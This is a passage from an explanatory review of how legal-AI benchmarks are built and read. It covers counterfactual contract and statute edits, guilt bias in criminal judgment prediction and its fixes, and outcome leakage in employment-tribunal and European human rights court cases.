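| Always "yes" | about 50% | about 66% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" to nearly every contract, altered or not. Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank it first because it has the highest F1 score, and describe its approach as high recall with low precision, but a program that always answered "yes" would have a higher F1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also filtered the alterations, so it had already accepted every flaw in the test when shown the passage. Recognising a flaw in a marked passage is evidently much easier than deciding whether a long contract contains one.

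Some of the "yes" answers about the originals may be correct, since the checks concerned the alterations and a real commercial contract can easily contain an ambiguity of its own. But that can't explain why GPT-4o-mini and Llama flagged the originals more often than the altered versions, which should contain nearly all the same flaws plus a new one. Some other difference between the files probably affected their answers.

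In a harder task, the models had to find the flawed passages and explain them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the tested models, graded the explanations out of five. Average scores were about 4 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. When an alteration broke a law, the tested models named the right law less than 14 percent of the time.

None of this measures how well a model follows a reversed clause. An auditor looking for planted flaws has to notice that two terms conflict, or that a term conflicts with the law. A customer asking about charges wants to know what the contract provides, and that contract may be consistent. A model could miss every planted contradiction and still report the charging clause correctly. It could also spot the contradictions and misreport the clause, since strong expectations about what contracts normally contain might help it notice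 an odd clause but also lead it to give the normal answer.

Some of the files could serve both purposes with a different question. After the meal-break edit, a tester could ask whether the contract guarantees breaks, and the correct answer would change from "yes" to "no". The edits that create internal conflicts are less useful. If one section requires the company to keep data for five years and another requires it to delete the data within two, there is no single correct answer.

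### When the text contradicts the model's memory

Reversing a clause is a stronger test when the opposite wording is much more common in the model's training text. Several legal tests from 2025 and 2026 make the correct answer differ from the usual one, but most do this by changing a statute or the question instead of a contract clause.

When a legislature amends a statute, the old and new texts form a counterfactual pair. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models Thai court cases with either the statute in force when the court decided or the current text. In one case, an insured woman died in Thailand without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The 1999 text did not list siblings among the heirs, and the court refused the claim in 2014. A 2015 amendment added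 siblings. A model answered "no" when given the old text and "yes" when given the new one.

On 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule, giving the models the wrong version lowered their scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. On 331 where it had changed only the wording, the wrong version didn't lower scores. Professional drafters wrote these harmless edits, which makes them a better comparison than any a tester is likely to invent. A model that answered only from memory would have scored the same with either text, so the 0.45-point drop is evidence that the models used the text they were given. It doesn't show how often they did, because an amended rule may not affect the case at hand and the grading also rewarded reasoning.

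*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) revised criminal provisions in 31 ways, for example by adding a condition or changing the length of a prison sentence, and tested five systems that predict judgments. The systems were reliable when the revision shouldn't have affected the outcome and struggled when it should have. Large language models adapted better only when the revision changed the sentence. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) interprets the results as models falling back on outdated law from their training. That may be right, but a model that ignored the statute for any reason would also do well when the answer should stay the same. Every system also handled explicit changes better than rephrased ones, and *LawShift* suggests that the systems may be matching keywords.

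The nearest figures for contracts come from Sadhu and colleagues, who kept the agreement fixed and changed the obligation they asked about. For each model, they found 12 non-disclosure agreements where the two questions had different correct answers. Six models changed their answers in six to eight of the 12 cases (50 to 67 percent). Pair consistency may have been lower, because a model that changed its answer could have got both questions wrong. These are rough estimates, with only 12 cases per model. They also come from changing the question, and a model can respond to a new question without reading the contract.

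Outside law, too, models can answer from memory instead of from the text they are given. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small models rules that contradicted known facts and asked them to reason from those rules. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent for the larger model and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for the smaller, and the models tended to recite what they had memorized.

The stronger models that Arbel and Hoffman tested were more responsive to the text. The researchers redrafted three contracts to reverse which party they favoured, so that a pro-buyer contract became pro-seller, and asked the models to predict the hidden term as before. Accuracy fell from 88 to 60 percent, below the 68 percent the models reached with only the contract's title. Arbel and Hoffman take this as evidence that the predictions changed with the text, but the deciding term was still hidden from the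 models. No one appears to have published the simpler test for consumer contracts, in which a strong current model is given a reversed clause and has to report it. Without that test, there is no direct measure of how often such models follow an unexpected clause.

### Would anyone write that clause?

Editing a document may itself affect the result. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised film reviews from originals, and it succeeded 77.3 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. On the revised premises and hypotheses, it did about as well as always giving the more common answer, so careful editing of short texts can leave little trace. Signs of editing matter most when a developer also trains a model on edited documents, because the model may then learn to associate text that looks edited with the unusual answer. Reversing clauses in both directions, from usual to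 unusual and from unusual to usual, removes that link. Wording that states the result gives the answer away more obviously, so *PROSE* (2026) bars phrases such as "not guilty" from its rewritten criminal cases.

An edit may also produce a term that no company would offer. If a contract promises to refund every customer ten times the price, a model may reasonably treat this as a typing error. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes how a model may correct or ignore information that appears wrong. Failure on such a clause would show how the model handles implausible text and reveal little about how it handles a generous but believable refund policy.

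Even a believable edit can make the contract inconsistent. If the charging clause is changed to require the customer's agreement, a later sentence about disputing charges "made without notice" no longer fits. The model then has to reconcile the two passages. If it follows the unedited one, the tester may record a failure to read, even though the model took into account a sentence the tester overlooked.

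Defenders of the method reply that unusual terms are the ones a reader most needs reported correctly. A customer who already knows that such companies rarely give refunds consults the contract in case this one is different, and learns very little from a model that repeats the norm. Real contracts do contain unusual terms. Arbel and Hoffman masked one clause in each of 119 recent commercial agreements, and all six of their models missed the same five clauses. A model-assisted review classified all five as the reverse of a conventional default. One let a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. A single departure from the norm can also be very expensive. In *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a casino dispute cited by Roy Choudhury and colleagues, the contract lacked the usual waiver of consequential damages, and the contractor became liable for $14.5 million,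 more than twenty times its fee.

The reply is convincing for any term that some real company has offered, but much less convincing for the tenfold refund. Testers can avoid this problem by borrowing the reversed clause from another company's contract instead of inventing one. For the charging clause, they could use the New York Times's promise. A lawyer would still need to check the borrowed clause in its new contract.

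Pair consistency, like a score on a balanced test, doesn't show how often customers will get a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of clauses that refuse refunds and 60 percent of clauses that grant them. Its pair consistency is at most 60 percent. If nine contracts in ten refuse refunds, the model still gives 91.5 percent of customers the right answer, but it tells four in ten of the customers who are owed a refund that they aren't.

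## Why do models trained on criminal judgments predict guilt for innocent defendants?

Models trained on criminal judgments predict guilt for innocent defendants mainly because those judgments contain almost no innocent defendants. The facts in a judgment also tend to come from a court or prosecutor who already considers the defendant guilty. Adding innocent cases to the training data corrects this error on similar cases, but has often failed to correct it on cases from other sources. Some models lean towards acquittal instead, and the same model can lean either way depending on its prompt.

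Two rates are needed to describe these mistakes:

false guilty rate = innocent defendants predicted guilty / all innocent defendants

false acquittal rate = guilty defendants predicted innocent / all guilty defendants

A model that always predicts guilt has a false guilty rate of 100 percent and a false acquittal rate of zero. A model that flips a coin has a rate of 50 percent for both. The two rates add up to 100 percent for any model whose verdicts don't depend on the case, so either rate isn't very informative without the other.

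The popular Chinese dataset CAIL2018 has no acquittals. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) largely explains why. Chinese prosecutors review each case before trial and drop those with too little evidence or no crime. Fewer than one in a thousand of the cases they take to court has ended in acquittal since 2010. Innocent suspects therefore appear mostly in decisions not to prosecute, which the authorities publish far less often than indictments.

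### Deleting one element of the crime

An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, collected non-prosecution decisions from the Chinese prosecutors' website. Prosecutors also drop cases for reasons other than innocence, such as the suspect's death, so two law students read every decision and kept only the 462 in which the suspect was innocent. An and colleagues added these cases to the CAIL2018 dataset, putting half in the training set, and trained five models on the combined data. Lawformer, a language model pretrained on Chinese legal cases, performed best, with 91.0 percent accuracy.

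Only about 92 of the innocent cases were in the test set, so a model could get that score without recognising any of them. To find out whether the models checked for innocence, An and colleagues relied on the four elements theory, which nearly all Chinese criminal judges use. Under this theory, there is a crime only if there is a subject (someone who can bear criminal responsibility), an object (the person or interest harmed), harmful conduct and a guilty mental state. For example, a bus passenger who picks up a dropped wallet to return it has not committed theft, because the guilty mental state is missing.

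Annotators marked which sentences in 685 convictions concerned each element. The researchers then deleted every sentence about one element and ran the models again. The table shows how often each model predicted the same charge as before.

| Model | Subject deleted | Mental state deleted | Object deleted | Conduct deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 77.2% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 57.4% |
| BiLSTM | 84.4% | 77.7% | 69.3% | 57.2% |
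| FewShot | 82.6% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 61.9% |
| BERT | 92.0% | 86.6% | 82.6% | 70.4% |
| Lawformer | 92.4% | 88.0% | 84.1% | 71.2% |

The two most accurate models changed their predictions least. Lawformer predicted the same charge in 71.2 percent of cases even without the sentences about what the defendant had done.

In the remaining 28.8 percent of cases, the model may have switched to a similar charge rather than predicted an acquittal, because all the cases involved one of seven charges that are easy to confuse, such as misappropriating funds and misappropriating public funds. Deleting the conduct also removed about 3.3 sentences per case, compared with 1.2 for deleting the subject, which could explain part of the difference between the columns.

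The deletions raised the models' estimated probability of innocence, but not by enough to change most verdicts. Such a strong bias toward guilt is unsurprising given the training data. If a training set had 100,000 convictions and 231 innocent cases, the prior odds of innocence would be about 1 to 430. A model that followed Bayes' rule would then predict an acquittal only if the case description were more than 430 times as likely for an innocent defendant as for a guilty one.

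### A knife and a baton

An and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned legal rules or only familiar wording. In Chinese law, carrying a weapon can turn forcible seizure (snatching someone's property) into robbery. The researchers edited 200 forcible seizure cases to say that the defendant was armed with either a knife, which is common in such cases, or a baton, which is uncommon. The correct charge in both versions was robbery.

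BERT still predicted forcible seizure in 14.5 percent of the knife cases and 88 percent of the baton cases. Lawformer did so in 48 percent of the knife cases and 84 percent of the baton cases. FewShot, a model designed to use legal attributes, still predicted it more than 90 percent of the time with either weapon.

BERT showed a similar gap between weapons when the researchers turned theft into robbery by adding violence. It kept the theft charge in 26 percent of cases where the thief hurt pursuers with a switchblade and in 88 percent where he pepper-sprayed guards. A baton may be a less obvious weapon in law than a knife, but pepper-spraying a guard is plainly violent, so BERT had probably learned to connect robbery with blades.

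The models' internal representations contained information about the elements of a crime, since a simple classifier could often use them to tell which element a sentence concerned. The classifier did slightly worse after the models had been trained to predict charges. On corruption cases, its F1 score fell from 67.0 percent with the original BERT to 62.0 percent with the version trained on charges. An and colleagues attribute the wrong predictions to shortcuts. For example, Lawformer treated the phrase "did not pay back the money" as a sign of misappropriation even when it described events after the investigation had begun.

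### Should silence count as innocence?

Whether the deletion test reveals a mistake depends on the model's task. Suppose a judgment describes a theft but omits the defendant's age. Most people charged with theft are old enough to be criminally responsible, and courts have little reason to discuss an age that nobody disputes, so a model predicting the court's decision should still predict theft. But if the task is to decide whether the text proves theft, the model should answer that it doesn't, because the prosecution must prove every element.

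An and colleagues took the stricter view. It is easiest to defend for conduct, since nobody should be found guilty of something the text never describes. It is harder to defend for the mental state, which readers routinely infer. If a man forces a lock at night and leaves with a television, few people need to be told what he intended. The 71.2 percent for missing conduct is therefore more troubling than the 92.4 percent for a missing subject, although it is lower.

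*PROSE* tests more carefully how models handle missing facts, by asking whether the supplied facts establish a particular charge. It uses four versions of each of 270 Chinese cases. The first has the full facts, and the second is shorter but still sufficient. The third has some relevant facts but not the decisive ones, and the fourth has only the accusation. Without the shorter sufficient version, a model could pass by treating every short text as insufficient.

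Before any training on the task, Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, accepted the charge in 63 percent of the insufficient versions from one source and 85 percent from the other. It wrongly rejected the charge in fewer than 4 percent of the sufficient versions.

Outside a criminal trial, the best response to a missing fact may be to ask for it. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested models on claims for unemployment insurance in Colorado. GPT 5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 were right on about 85 percent of complete files. When the file lacked a fact needed for a decision, GPT 5.2 withheld judgment in 30 percent of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 8 percent. A legal assistant that had to answer "guilty" or "innocent" couldn't withhold judgment, so a test that offers only those two answers can't show whether a model believes the defendant is guilty or failed to notice that something is missing.

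### Writing innocence into the facts

Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in *Beyond Guilt* by changing the facts so that they supported innocence. Their benchmark, LJPIV, follows a three-stage test of criminal liability that is common in civil-law countries. The man who left a railway station with a stranger's suitcase could be innocent at any of the stages:

| Stage | Question | Why the man might be innocent |
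|---|---|---|
| Offence | Does the act meet the definition of the crime? | He thought the suitcase was his own |
| Unlawfulness | Did he have a legal justification? | The suitcase was on fire, and he carried it away from a crowd |
| Culpability | Can the law hold him responsible? | He was a young child |

The stages come in this order, and a case ends if it fails any one of them. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite guilty cases from three existing collections so that each failed one stage, and people checked the rewritten cases. The resulting dataset, LJPIV, has equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases.

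Even the best legal language model available in 2024 had an F1 score below 0.3. DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model, got 61.07 percent of the guilty cases right and none of the innocent ones, an average of about 31 percent. A program that answered "innocent" every time would have got half the cases right. Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of a suitable dataset with innocent cases.

Zhang and colleagues improved the results with prompts that followed the three stages and by fine-tuning on the new cases. The gains were larger on cases from the collection used for training than on cases from the others. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, repeated the fine-tuning with another small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured the difference. Fine-tuning lowered the false guilty rate from 53.21 to 9.29 percent on rewritten cases from CAIL2018,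 but only from 56.40 to 47.60 percent on rewritten cases from ELAM, a different Chinese collection.

Jeong and Lee think the model learned artificial signs of innocence. In one rewritten case, a man chokes his wife to stop her jumping off a building. He continues until she no longer responds, then locks the door and leaves, thinking she has fallen asleep. The rewrite gives him an innocent purpose but keeps most of the original killing, so a model could learn to look for a purpose that doesn't fit the events instead of working out whether the man was responsible.

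### Real acquittals in South Korea

To test the models on real acquittals, Jeong and Lee assembled Natural Innocent, a collection of 3,412 first-instance judgments from South Korea (2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions). They chose these judgments because first-instance courts examine the facts most fully. They found the acquittals by searching for legal phrases such as "lack of proof" and "self-defense". A police investigator checked which of the three stages had led to each acquittal.

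The table gives the false guilty rate followed by the false acquittal rate. All three systems use Qwen-2.5-7B. The untuned model and the lawyer system received prompts that went through the three stages. In the lawyer system, the same model also argued for the defence.

| Test cases | Untuned model | Fine-tuned on LJPIV | Untuned model with lawyer role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, CAIL2018 (rewritten innocent cases) | 53.21% / 3.93% | 9.29% / 27.14% | 10.71% / 33.93% |
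| Chinese, ELAM (rewritten innocent cases) | 56.40% / 5.60% | 47.60% / 2.40% | 23.20% / 21.60% |
| South Korean (real acquittals) | 84.49% / 9.99% | 82.93% / 50.12% | 16.69% / 31.29% |

Jeong and Lee highlight the fall from 82.93 to 16.69 percent on the Korean cases. The first figure comes from the fine-tuned model, but the second comes from the untuned model with the lawyer role added. Without that role, the untuned model's figure was 84.49 percent, which is a closer comparison and gives almost the same improvement.

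Anyone repeating the experiment will get somewhat different numbers because the public release of *Natural Innocent* is a revised edition. It contains 3,200 cases, including 98 acquittals for lack of culpability, down from 226.

### Was it the change of country and language?

The fine-tuned model learned from Chinese cases, but the new test uses Korean texts about Korean law, and its innocent cases are real instead of rewritten. Because these differences were introduced together, the 82.93 percent alone isn't enough to conclude that artificial signs of innocence caused this result.

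The training can fail to transfer even between collections of cases from the same country and in the same language. The fine-tuned model's false guilty rate was 9.29 percent on one Chinese collection and 47.60 percent on another, although the innocent cases in both were made in the same way.

*PROSE* found an even larger failure within China. It fine-tuned two models on matched pairs of guilty and innocent cases, and both scored about 99 percent on new pairs of the same kind. On the cases with missing evidence, however, their false guilty rates were 94 to 97 percent. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 63 to 96.5 percent on one source and from 85 to 94.3 percent on the other.

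Guilty and innocent labels were equally common in those pairs, so the models had no reason to learn that guilt was more common. They may have learned to predict guilt unless the text contained the kind of fact that an editor adds to make someone innocent. That rule would work on nearly every pair, but it would also predict guilt for a bare accusation, which contains no such fact. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The test also used cases where evidence was missing, while many of the Korean texts may contain facts that point to innocence.

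Artificial signs of innocence can't fully explain the Korean figures. The untuned model had a false guilty rate of 84.49 percent without having seen any of the rewritten cases, so the problem existed before fine-tuning, which failed to remove it. The fine-tuned model also wrongly predicted innocence for half of the guilty defendants. Its two error rates add up to 133 percent, so it predicted guilt more often for innocent defendants than for guilty ones. A model that predicted innocence only when it found a familiar sign would have predicted guilt for nearly everyone. The change of language or legal system could well have caused these extra errors.

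The content of the descriptions may also be a cause. Jeong and Lee took the facts from the charges, which set out the prosecution's case. About 69 percent of the acquittals were at the offence stage, where lack of proof was one of the most common grounds. If a description states that the defendant deceived an investor but omits that the evidence was weak, guilt is a reasonable prediction from the text even though the court acquitted.

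Other causes seem enough to explain why the training transferred badly, but the change of country and language may have made the Korean result much worse. Researchers could separate the causes by testing the same fine-tuned model on real Chinese non-prosecution decisions and on the Korean cases translated into Chinese.

### What the defence lawyer costs

In Jeong and Lee's system, one model plays both judge and lawyer. At the offence stage, the model first extracts who did what to whom and with what state of mind. It then gives a provisional verdict as judge. Next, as lawyer, it must either find reasonable doubt and quote the facts that support it, or reply "No Objection". The judge reconsiders and may accept only arguments that fit the facts. The same exchange follows for unlawfulness and culpability unless an earlier stage ends in acquittal.

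In one case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came back with a knife and stabbed the defendant. The defendant pinned him down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police arrived, and the man died. In a provisional verdict, the judge found that the danger had passed once the knife was gone. The lawyer cited the man's continuing death threats and the defendant's two calls to the police, and the final verdict was self-defence.

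The system acquitted more innocent defendants, but also more guilty ones. On the CAIL2018 cases, its false guilty rate fell from 53.21 to 10.71 percent, while its false acquittal rate rose from 3.93 to 33.93 percent. In a group of 100 innocent and 100 guilty defendants, total errors would fall from about 57 to 45.

Whether the lawyer role does more good than harm depends on how many defendants are innocent, because in a court where nearly everyone is guilty, it would mostly free guilty people. Jeong and Lee cite the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful guilty verdict counts as ten wrongful acquittals, then on these figures the lawyer role does more good than harm only when more than about 7 percent of defendants are innocent.

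Some of the false acquittals may be avoidable. Of the 404 on the Korean cases, 370 came at the offence stage. In about 68 percent of those 370, the model's final label was "NO" even though the elements of the crime were present according to its own reasoning. A stronger model should make this mistake less often.

The lawyer role doesn't account for all of the improvement either. When Jeong and Lee removed it from the complete system, the false guilty rate on the CAIL2018 cases rose to 27.86 percent, still far below the 53.21 percent of the simpler three-stage prompt. On ELAM, the version without a lawyer had a false guilty rate of 38.80 percent and a false acquittal rate of 2 percent, and it made slightly fewer mistakes overall than the complete system. They describe the lawyer as a counterweight that makes verdicts "fairer rather than sharper".

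Replacing the lawyer with a neutral critic left the false guilty rate at about 56 percent on both collections, so the instruction to argue for the defence mattered. But adding the lawyer to the model fine-tuned on LJPIV made the system acquit nearly everyone, guilty or innocent, with false acquittal rates of about 99 percent.

*PROSE* also found this trade-off when it tested the lawyer system on Qwen3-8B. On the larger set of cases with missing evidence, the false guilty rate fell from 63 to 20.5 percent, but the false acquittal rate rose from 3.25 to 32.75 percent.

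The lawyer system helped other models less. On the Korean cases, GPT-4.1-mini's false guilty rate fell only from 59.71 to 58.46 percent. Llama-3.1-8B predicted guilt more often with the system, so its false guilty rate rose from 36.73 to 46.39 percent while its false acquittal rate fell from 45.08 to 19.05 percent.

### Guilt is not every model's usual answer

When Jeong and Lee gave Qwen-2.5-7B a plain prompt without the three stages, it erred mostly towards acquittal. On the CAIL2018 cases, it predicted guilt for 29.64 percent of the innocent defendants and acquittal for 70.36 percent of the guilty ones. It therefore predicted guilt at the same rate for both groups, so its verdicts did not distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

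With the same model and cases, the three-stage prompt with extracted facts turned this lean towards acquittal into the 53.21 percent false guilty rate. Training data alone therefore can't explain which way a model leans. Fine-tuning doesn't always push in the same direction either. When *PROSE* applied the LJPIV method to Qwen3-8B, the model tended to reject charges even when the evidence was sufficient.

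Newer, much larger models recognise many innocent suspects. Lu and colleagues built a test from 4,630 real decisions by Chinese prosecutors, with four possible outcomes: prosecution, insufficient evidence, no criminal liability, and guilt that doesn't call for punishment. Seven models had an average F1 score of 0.90 on prosecutions and 0.48 on the other outcomes combined. F1 is usually lower for rare answers, so this gap may not reflect a lean towards guilt. On a sample with 25 cases of each outcome, so that three-quarters of the suspects were not prosecuted, all five models tested scored higher on non-prosecution than on prosecution. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a basic prompt, scored about 0.86 for insufficient evidence and 0.85 for no criminal liability.

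Lu and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3-8B the rarer outcomes through reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer in the right format. When 55 percent of the training cases had insufficient evidence, the model found 91 percent of such cases in the test, up from 24 percent before training. But only 8 percent of its "insufficient evidence" answers were correct, down from 64 percent. The model went from giving that answer less than half as often as such cases occurred in the test to giving it about eleven times as often, so the reward had taught it a different usual answer.

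## Do models that predict court outcomes rely on wording that gives the result away?

Models that predict outcomes from published judgments rely on wording that gives the result away, but the extent varies widely between collections of cases. One model's score fell 30 points when researchers removed the paragraph numbers from human rights cases. Another's fell only 1.4 points when researchers removed 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome from employment cases. Models can also forecast some outcomes from documents written before the decision, though usually with much lower scores.

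### How a judgment reveals its outcome

Suppose a worker claims pay for nine days of unused holiday. The judgment may read "the claimant failed to show that she had any holiday left" if the tribunal rejects the claim, or "the company failed to pay for nine days' holiday" if it accepts it. A model could predict both outcomes correctly from who "failed", without comparing the worker's leave with her payslips.

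This is outcome leakage, where wording in the input gives away a result that nobody would know when making a real prediction. A model that relies on this wording does use the document, unlike a model that always gives the same answer, but it uses the wrong part. The simple checks miss the problem because the model's answers vary from case to case, it scores well on a balanced test, and it does much worse without the document. A counterfactual pair can expose this reliance if the tester changes the holiday records but leaves the word "failed" in place.

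A judgment's account of the facts can give away the result even without a telltale phrase. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why the facts in a judgment differ from the facts known beforehand. Each side revises its account in response to the other, and witnesses may change their evidence. The court then decides which disputed facts to accept, and describes only those that matter under the rules it applies. If the worker filed her claim too late, the judgment may discuss dates at length and barely mention holiday, so a model could learn to associate long discussions of dates with defeat. Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Does Lawyering Matter?*, report critics' objection that statements of fact in published opinions are selective summaries, "written by the decision-makers themselves and tailored for consistency with the decision".

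### Two hundred phrases from employment cases

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, looked for leakage in 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One judgment often decides several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, so they predicted the outcome of each of the 33,158 claims separately.

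The models received a summary of the facts, averaging about 81 tokens, and a description of the claim, averaging about six. Language models had written both from the finished judgment. The instructions for the summaries were designed to keep the outcome out, but the summaries could still contain hints of it.

Each claim had one of three labels: win, loss or other (such as an order for more evidence). A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert with access to the full judgments labelled the 1,128 test claims. Settled claims counted as losses, although a worker who settles may well have received money.

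The best models reached a macro-F1 of about 62, averaged over the three outcomes. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law scored about 51 when given the same summaries and descriptions. DeepSeek, a large language model, scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. The comparison with the students is not quite fair, because the best models had learned from thousands of labelled claims how often each type succeeds.

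The students also noted where the text revealed the outcome, and 289 of the test claims (26 percent) were flagged by at least one student. The trained models did better on the flagged claims, except for one that used only single words. Perhaps that model did no better because "failed" reveals much less without the words that show who failed.

Watson and colleagues then examined a model whose features were 5,000 three-word phrases. DeepSeek classified 200 of these as revealing the outcome, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". The researchers tested the model with only those phrases, and then without them.

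| Version of the model | Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All | All | 62.27 |
| Revealing phrases only | Only the 200 | Only the 200 | 56.07 |
| Phrases masked at test time | All | All but the 200 | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the phrases | All but the 200 | All but the 200 | 61.62 |

A model that always predicted a loss would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection. The 200 phrases alone therefore provided about 85 percent of the original model's advantage over always predicting a loss.

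### How much reliance does a 1.42-point fall show?

Macro-F1 fell from 62.27 to 60.85, so the original model depended only slightly on these particular phrases. If macro-F1 roughly tracks accuracy, the 1.42-point drop is a net loss of about 16 correct answers out of 1,128.

A loss that small could be due to chance, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 30 right answers became wrong and 14 wrong ones became right, but a plausible one if the numbers were 70 and 54. Claims from the same judgment also share a summary of the facts, so the test contains less independent evidence than 1,128 separate cases would. The further difference between masking and retraining is only 0.77 points, or about nine claims.

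The 200 phrases can account for most of a model's performance, yet masking them can make little difference if other phrases carry the same information. If a summary contains "claimant failed to show", masking "claimant failed to" might still leave "failed to show", depending on how the masking treats overlapping phrases. The summary may also contain genuine evidence that points to the same result, such as a missing payslip.

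The 1.42 points therefore measure only what the model loses when everything else remains available. Its total reliance on leakage could be much larger if the remaining phrases also leak. The retrained model's score of 61.62 doesn't show that it uses the facts properly either, because its input is still a summary of a finished judgment, and masking phrases can't restore the facts that the court left out.

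### Which phrases leak?

All three experiments depend on DeepSeek's list of 200 phrases, and lawyers only partly agreed with it. A law professor and a PhD candidate each classified a sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73 percent of the phrases. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67 percent and with the professor on 53 percent.

DeepSeek had classified 20 of the 30 phrases as revealing, so someone who called every phrase revealing would also have agreed with it 67 percent of the time. Someone who flipped a coin would have agreed about half the time. With only 30 phrases, the professor's 53 percent could reflect a true agreement rate from about 35 to 71 percent.

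Some of the disagreement is understandable, because "claimant failed to" reveals the result when followed by "prove her case" but not when followed by "return from leave". Watson and colleagues also list "unauthorised deduction from" as a revealing phrase that predicted a win. But unauthorised deduction from wages is an ordinary type of claim, and a worker would use those words when filing one. The phrase may predict a win simply because such claims often succeed. A model that relies on it would be favouring the usual answer for that type of claim, which is a different shortcut from reading the result in the text.

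Any phrases on the list that don't reveal the outcome would make the revealing-phrases-only model look more dependent on leakage than it was. Revealing phrases missing from the list would make the falls in the masking experiments too small, understating the models' reliance on leakage. The second problem could be large, because the list leaves out 4,800 phrases. If just 5 percent of those reveal the outcome, there are 240 unlisted revealing phrases, more than the list contains. The lawyers checked only ten unlisted phrases, and at that rate a sample of ten would contain no revealing phrases about 60 percent of the time.

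Watson and colleagues reply that the list of phrases in such experiments needs to cover most of the strongest cues but doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. This is a reasonable defence of their finding that revealing phrases help a model, but weaker support for their claim that models keep extracting "genuine legal signals" after cleaning, which depends on how much leakage the list missed. A useful comparison would be to remove 200 equally influential phrases that lawyers agree don't reveal the outcome. If the score fell by the same amount, the original fall would be weak evidence of leakage in particular.

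### When paragraph numbers predict the verdict

The fall was much larger in cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined a popular collection of about 11,000 cases. Models had to predict from the facts section whether the Court had found a violation.

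About 2,600 of the roughly 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected them without examining their merits, often for a formal reason such as a missed deadline. The collection labelled these cases "non-violation". Their facts sections almost always began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In admissible cases, this information was in an earlier section that the collection left out. That section had numbered paragraphs, so the paragraph numbering in the facts section started higher in admissible cases.

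A model could therefore identify many non-violations from low paragraph numbers or the word "represented", neither of which has anything to do with human rights. When Santosh and colleagues inserted "represented" into the facts of cases where the Court had found a violation, the models' predictions flipped.

They also removed the paragraph numbers, first only from the test cases and then from the training cases too. These are close equivalents of Watson and colleagues' masking and retraining:

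| Macro-F1 | Employment claims, 200 phrases | Human rights cases, paragraph numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.27 | 81.23 |
| Cue removed at test time | 60.85 | 51.16 |
| Model retrained without the cue | 61.62 | 82.67 |

The 30-point drop left the human rights model doing about as well as a coin flip. Part of the drop may have come from the model being unfamiliar with text that had no paragraph numbers, but the model clearly relied heavily on the numbers. Retraining without them still raised the score slightly, so a high score after retraining does not rule out heavy reliance before it.

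It's also compatible with the model relying on another irrelevant cue, because removing the paragraph numbers left the word "represented" in place. Santosh and colleagues found that the retrained model still gave great weight to isolated words like this. To find more of them, they trained simple decision trees to predict the outcome from words, removed the words the trees used, and repeated the process. An expert on the Court then marked which of the removed words were legally irrelevant.

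The researchers used adversarial training to discourage the model from using these words, the length of the text or the identity of the accused state. They added components that tried to guess each of these things from the model's internal representation of the case. Training adjusted that representation to reduce

loss on the outcome − λ₁ × loss on the words − λ₂ × loss on the length − λ₃ × loss on the state

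where each λ sets how strongly training discourages that cue. Because of the minus signs, the representation improves when it helps to predict the outcome and when it makes the other guesses worse.

The final model scored 81.53, almost the same as the original model's score. To see whether it now used more relevant text, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced it with those the expert had selected. If the expert had chosen five paragraphs in a case, the researchers counted how many were among the model's top five. The overlap rose from 29.7 to 34.5 percent on the test cases, while random selection would give 28.2 percent. The original model was barely better than chance at finding the relevant paragraphs, despite its score of 81. The expert had marked only a few cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and most of the gap between the model and the expert remained.

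The paragraph numbers come from the finished judgment, so using them is outcome leakage. The accused state is known from the start, and some states violate particular rights more often than others. A model built to forecast outcomes may reasonably use that information, but one meant to assess the merits of a complaint should not.

### Documents written before the decision

A more direct way to prevent leakage is to use documents that predate the decision. The human rights court publishes some, called communicated cases, which it writes when it asks a government to respond to a complaint, often years before the judgment. Each one summarises the applicant's account and lists questions for the government.

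In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues trained models on these documents and, separately, on the facts sections of the final decisions in the same cases. The table shows macro-F1 for two of their three models, a support vector machine (a simple classifier based on short word sequences) and a version of BERT for long documents.

| Year of decision | Simple classifier, before decision | Simple classifier, after decision | BERT, before decision | BERT, after decision |
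|---|---|---|---|---|
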